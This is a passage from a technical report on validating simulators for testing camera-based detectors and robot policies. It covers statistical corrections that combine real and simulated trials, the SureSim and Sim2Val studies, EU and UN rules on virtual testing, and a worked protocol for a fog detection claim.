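| Unaltered | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Different background objects | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Different lighting | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Different table texture | 25.7% | 35.0% |
| Object moved by up to 10 cm | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Different starting position of the arm | 5.7% | 23.3% |

Moving the camera reduced performance far more than any other visual change. For policies trained only on real data, performance fell by 19.4 percentage points, about three times the drop from changing the lighting (6.4 points).

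Turning the camera may disrupt a policy more than dimming the light because it moves objects in the picture. If a camera 1 m from a mug turns by 2 degrees, the mug appears where an object about 3.5 cm to the side would have appeared before. A policy that has learned to link positions in the picture directly to arm positions will reach for the wrong place. A dimmer lamp makes the mug harder to see but doesn't change where it appears.

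Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation. The OpenVLA-OFT policy they tested lost 37.4 points when the camera changed and 11.3 when the lighting changed, again a ratio of about three to one. The two studies used different policies, tasks and sizes of change, so the nearly equal ratios are partly luck. But both suggest that developers should worry more about a camera being knocked out of place than about an ordinary change in lighting.

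Adding simulated demonstrations to the training data reduced the loss caused by a moved camera to 10.0 points, which is evidence that the scenes are useful for training. To assess the rebuilt scenes as tests, Zhang and colleagues used them to run the policies that had been trained on real demonstrations. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.887 across the ten tasks, but the real rates came from the unaltered condition. One task had a success rate of 73.3% in simulation and 50.0% in reality.

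The correlation therefore doesn't show whether tests in the rebuilt scenes would have found that moving the camera hurt performance more than any other visual change. The June 2026 comparison doesn't show this either, because its only visual changes were to blur, contrast and lighting. Zhang and colleagues could test this with their set-up. They could move the simulated camera by the same amount as the real one, run the same policies and compare how many points each policy loses in simulation and in reality.

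## Combining simulated tests with a few real ones

A team that can run only a few real trials can use them to improve a large simulated test. The team runs the model on a few scenes both in the simulator and in the real world, measures how far the simulator is off on average, and corrects the large test's result by that amount. Statisticians call the general method *prediction-powered inference*.

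### Correcting the simulated average

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 70% of 10,000 simulated night scenes. The tester draws another 100 scenes by the same random rules and sets each one up twice, in the simulator and on a real street. The detector finds 75 of these pedestrians in the photographs but only 68 in the renders, so the simulator understated the detection rate by 7 percentage points. Adding those 7 points to the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 77%.

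Let Sⱼ be the outcome in simulated scene j (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), and let Rᵢ and Sᵢ be the real and simulated outcomes of pair i. With N simulated scenes and n pairs, the formula is

estimate = (1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ)

The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, because the simulator's average enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What a poor simulator costs is precision. The simulated scenes and the pairs are separate random draws, so their variances add:

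variance = σ_S² / N + (σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S) / n

Here σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them within pairs. With unlimited simulation, the first term vanishes. If the real and simulated outcomes also have the same standard deviation σ, the rest simplifies to 2(1 − ρ)σ²/n. Testing on the n real scenes alone gives a variance of σ²/n, so the correction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ).

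At a correlation of 0.8 this factor is 40%, so 100 real scenes give the same precision as 250 would without simulation. At 0.5 it is 100%, and the simulation doesn't improve the estimate. Below 0.5 the team would do better to ignore the simulated results, because subtracting a weakly related number adds more noise than it removes.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a correlation of 0.5 can look like good agreement. If the detector's outcomes match on 89 of the 100 pairs in the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the photographs alone. If the same totals of 75 and 68 came from only 81 matches, the standard error would be 4.3 points with or without the 10,000 renders, so they would not make the estimate more precise. The 85% agreement in 3DB's studio photographs lies between these two cases.

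### Giving the simulator less weight

The tester can avoid this loss of precision by applying only part of the correction:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ + b · ((1/N) Σ Sⱼ − (1/n) Σ Sᵢ)

The formula adjusts the real average for luck in the choice of pairs. If the paired scenes were easier than usual in the simulator, they were probably a bit easier in reality too, so the formula lowers the real average. The weight b sets the size of the adjustment. A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves the real average unchanged.

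With unlimited simulation, the variance is (σ_R² − 2bρσ_Rσ_S + b²σ_S²)/n. It is smallest at b = ρσ_R/σ_S, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ_R²/n. These are the variances as a share of the real-only variance, for equal σ_R and σ_S:

| Correlation | Full correction (b = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
| 0 | 200% | 100% |

In theory, an estimate that combines real and simulated tests using the best weight, b, is never worse than one from real tests alone. But in practice the tester has to estimate b from the same few pairs of real and simulated tests, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

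### SureSim: 60 pairs and a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied the full correction to robots and called the method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to turn one photograph of each into a 3D model. A camera-guided robot arm had to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, both in the real world and in simulation. It scored between 0 and 1 depending on how much of the task it completed. For the large simulated test, the researchers used up to about 2,100 more objects from an existing collection.

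They tested two policies: a diffusion policy trained only to pick up a tomato, and π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 pairs:

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

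The full correction can help only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. In the last row they vary twice as much, as the formula predicts for a correlation near zero. π0 averaged a real score of 0.98 from those three positions, so there were few failures to predict, and the simulator didn't predict the right ones.

For the diffusion policy, the variances suggest that SureSim could have saved nearly half of the real trials. It saved less because its confidence intervals are deliberately cautious. They hold for any number of trials and don't assume that averages follow a bell curve. With 700 extra simulations, the average 90% interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160.

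The researchers also found an easy way to make the simulated scores more predictive. For each real starting position, they simulated 20 attempts from slightly different positions within a 2 cm square and averaged the results. Someone testing a detector could do the same with tiny camera movements, as long as they also did it for the unpaired scenes.

A weakness of the experiment is that the extra objects came from a different collection, while SureSim's guarantee assumes that all the objects come from one population. π0 averaged 0.82 on the simulated copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the extra ones. The correction from the pairs was only about +0.005, so the corrected estimate is roughly 0.78, below π0's average real score of 0.825. The extra objects may be harder in reality too, or their 3D models may be worse. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal collection, with thousands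 of real objects and matching 3D models, doesn't exist yet.

### Sim2Val: recorded drives

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the weighted version to driving. Their simulator rebuilds recorded drives with a neural network and can render new camera views when the simulated car leaves the original path. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives through intersections, plus 781 drives that were only simulated. For each drive they measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane.

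The real and simulated distances had correlations above 0.9, and the simulation cut the variance of the estimates by up to 82.9%. For the distance to other vehicles at intersections, a real-only test would have needed 807 drives to match the precision of the 138 pairs. The correlation for this measure was 0.995, so the number of simulations had become the main limit. With finite N, the best possible variance factor is

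1 − ρ² · N / (N + n)

Even a perfect simulator would have left 138/919, or 15%, of the variance.

These results are for driving distances, which depend on steering and planning as well as on what the cameras show. A car could keep its distance both in simulation and in the real world while its detector made different mistakes in each.

A test with a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed was much less successful. Its real and simulated errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Luo and colleagues then used some of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs would then be as good as 200 real-only trials. But training the small model took another 50 pairs, so the net saving was about five trials.

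The weighted version can also produce unreliable confidence intervals. Badithela and colleagues tried it on artificial data with a known average, using the intervals that Luo and colleagues recommend. In some settings the intervals missed the true average more often than they should have, and the misses became more frequent as the number of simulations grew.

Both methods estimate averages, and neither can prove that failures are very rare. Even if real and simulated outcomes match on all 200 pairs, the model could succeed in simulation but fail in reality on 1.5% of scenes, since a sample of 200 pairs would contain no such scene about 5% of the time. Rendering a million more simulated scenes wouldn't lower that 1.5% limit.

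### A daylight correction can make a fog estimate worse

The paired scenes must come from the same conditions that the claim is about. For the invented detector at the start of this report, the clear-weather correction is 90 − 70 = +20 points. The detector found 65% in the simulated fog, which was too thin, so adding the correction gives 85%. The real figure is 60%, so the correction increases the error from 5 points to 25.

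If the simulator is off by b_day in daylight and b_fog in fog, correcting the fog result with daylight data leaves an error of b_fog − b_day. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, so with enough daylight pairs, the tester would get a very narrow interval around the wrong number. This is a practical risk, since the two versions of Virtual KITTI both matched real videos in clear weather but gave widely different results for rain.

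A claim about fog needs pairs of real and simulated images of foggy scenes. For a claim about average performance over a year of driving, the tester can draw pairs at random from the whole year's mix of conditions, but a separate claim about each condition needs enough pairs from that condition. The tester may also choose to photograph real versions of extra scenes where the model failed in simulation, as long as those pairs get less weight in the calculation to restore the original mix.

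Luo and colleagues point out that a real drive can be paired with a similar simulated scene from a database instead of an exact copy, or even with the average simulated result for a category such as urban night driving. A loose match lowers the correlation and so saves fewer real trials, but it doesn't bias the estimate if the unpaired scenes follow the same rules.

### What regulators require of virtual tests

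Manufacturers of driverless vehicles have to show regulators that their simulators are good enough. In the European Union, the main rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which remains in force. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. Manufacturers may submit simulated tests, but the approval authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road.

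The regulation also requires a *credibility assessment* of the simulator. The manufacturer has to document the models and the data behind them, identify which settings affect the results most, and compare simulated results with real ones. It also has to estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins to match. The regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses how to measure their agreement and has to justify why the remaining gap is acceptable for the purpose of the test.

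Some of the models and measures in the regulation concern camera images, and others concern how the vehicle moves:

| Listed in the regulation | Camera images | Vehicle dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model | Yes | No |
| Weather model | Yes | Yes, if rain or ice changes the grip |
| Steering, braking and powertrain models | No | Yes |
| Detection rate | Yes | No |
| Position, speed and acceleration over time | Indirectly | Yes |
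| Time to collision and start of braking | Yes | Yes |

Evidence that a simulator reproduces a car's dynamics doesn't show that its camera images are realistic enough to test perception. A simulated car may stop within centimetres of where the real one does because its brake model is good and the target was easy to see. This match doesn't show when the car would detect a pedestrian in fog. The manufacturer may validate the camera model separately or as part of the whole system. The regulation requires evidence that perception copes with adverse conditions, but its minimum list of physical tests doesn't specify any fog density.

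The regulation requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". Paired tests can't show this. For example, pairs run in daylight can't establish how the simulator performs in fog. The regulation also requires the assessment to define the limits within which the simulator may be used, which is more achievable.

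*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added detailed requirements for automated parking but left the credibility assessment unchanged.

The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its safety guidelines for automated driving led to draft rules on the credibility of virtual tests, which appear in *ADS* (2024), an entry on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for driverless systems, number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

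A companion proposal, the Global Technical Regulation, calls for virtual, track and road tests plus a documented safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft relies on this kind of safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. As in the EU, the manufacturer would have to argue that its simulator is close enough to reality.

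### A worked protocol for one claim

Suppose the operator of a driverless shuttle wants to claim that detector A finds at least 85% of adult pedestrians 20 to 50 m ahead, in daytime fog with visibility of 100 to 200 m, along one route. All the numbers below are invented.

1. *Declare the conditions.* Before any testing, the operator writes down the claim, the camera, the software version and the pass mark. It also sets the mix of places, distances and visibilities, using a year of weather records for the route.

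2. *Choose the models.* The operator adds four other detectors, including the previous version of A. The pass mark applies only to A, and each detector gets its own correction. The other four help to show whether the simulated fog ranks detectors better than ordinary clear photographs do. All five can use the same photographs, so this adds very little work outdoors.

3. *Calibrate the simulator.* The operator measures the visibility in the simulated fog and fixes the camera's exposure settings. It then runs 30 trial pairs to see whether the correlation is high enough to be useful. With so few pairs, a measured correlation of 0.7 could easily be 0.45 or 0.85 in truth. The operator may adjust the simulator after this trial, so these pairs don't count towards the final result.

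4. *Freeze everything and collect the pairs.* The operator draws 200 combinations of place and distance at random. Nobody can order fog, so it waits for suitable mornings, closes the road, photographs a volunteer in each position and records the visibility. It then renders each scene with the measured visibility. If the test mornings were foggier than the declared mix, it reweights the pairs.

5. *Score the photographs by hand.* The correction treats the real scores as the truth, so mistakes in them go straight into the result. Automatic scoring can be unreliable. For robot tasks, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite a test of 13 automatic judges built on vision-language models. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of only 0.77.

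6. *Calculate the result.* Detector A finds 84% of the pedestrians in 5,000 unpaired renders. On the 200 pairs, it finds 182 in the photographs and 170 in the renders, including 169 that it finds in both. The correlation is 0.70 and the best weight is 0.54, so the estimate is

   91 + 0.54 × (84 − 85) = 90.5%

The standard error is 1.5 points, and the one-sided 95% lower limit is 88%, which is above the pass mark. With photographs alone, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the operator would need about 380 photographs to reduce it to 1.5. With the full correction, it would be 1.9 points, hardly better than with photographs alone.

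7. *Check for dependence.* This calculation treats the 200 pairs as independent. If they came from only ten mornings, they would share the fog and light of those mornings. The operator should then calculate the error bar by resampling whole mornings, and the detector might no longer pass.

8. *Keep making spot checks.* Each winter the operator photographs 30 new scenes and compares the average gap between real and simulated results with the original gap. The uncertainty in this comparison is about 10 points either way, so it would reveal a broken camera or a serious change in the software but could miss a smaller decline. A retrained detector needs a new set of pairs.

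The operator can then publish the estimate, its lower limit, the pairs and a statement of where the result applies. The result covers this version of detector A, with this camera, for adults 20 to 50 m away on this route, in daytime fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 m, but not children, night, rain or thicker fog. If the visibility drops to 80 m, the shuttle is outside the tested range, and the operator needs other evidence that it can drive safely or a rule that makes it stop.
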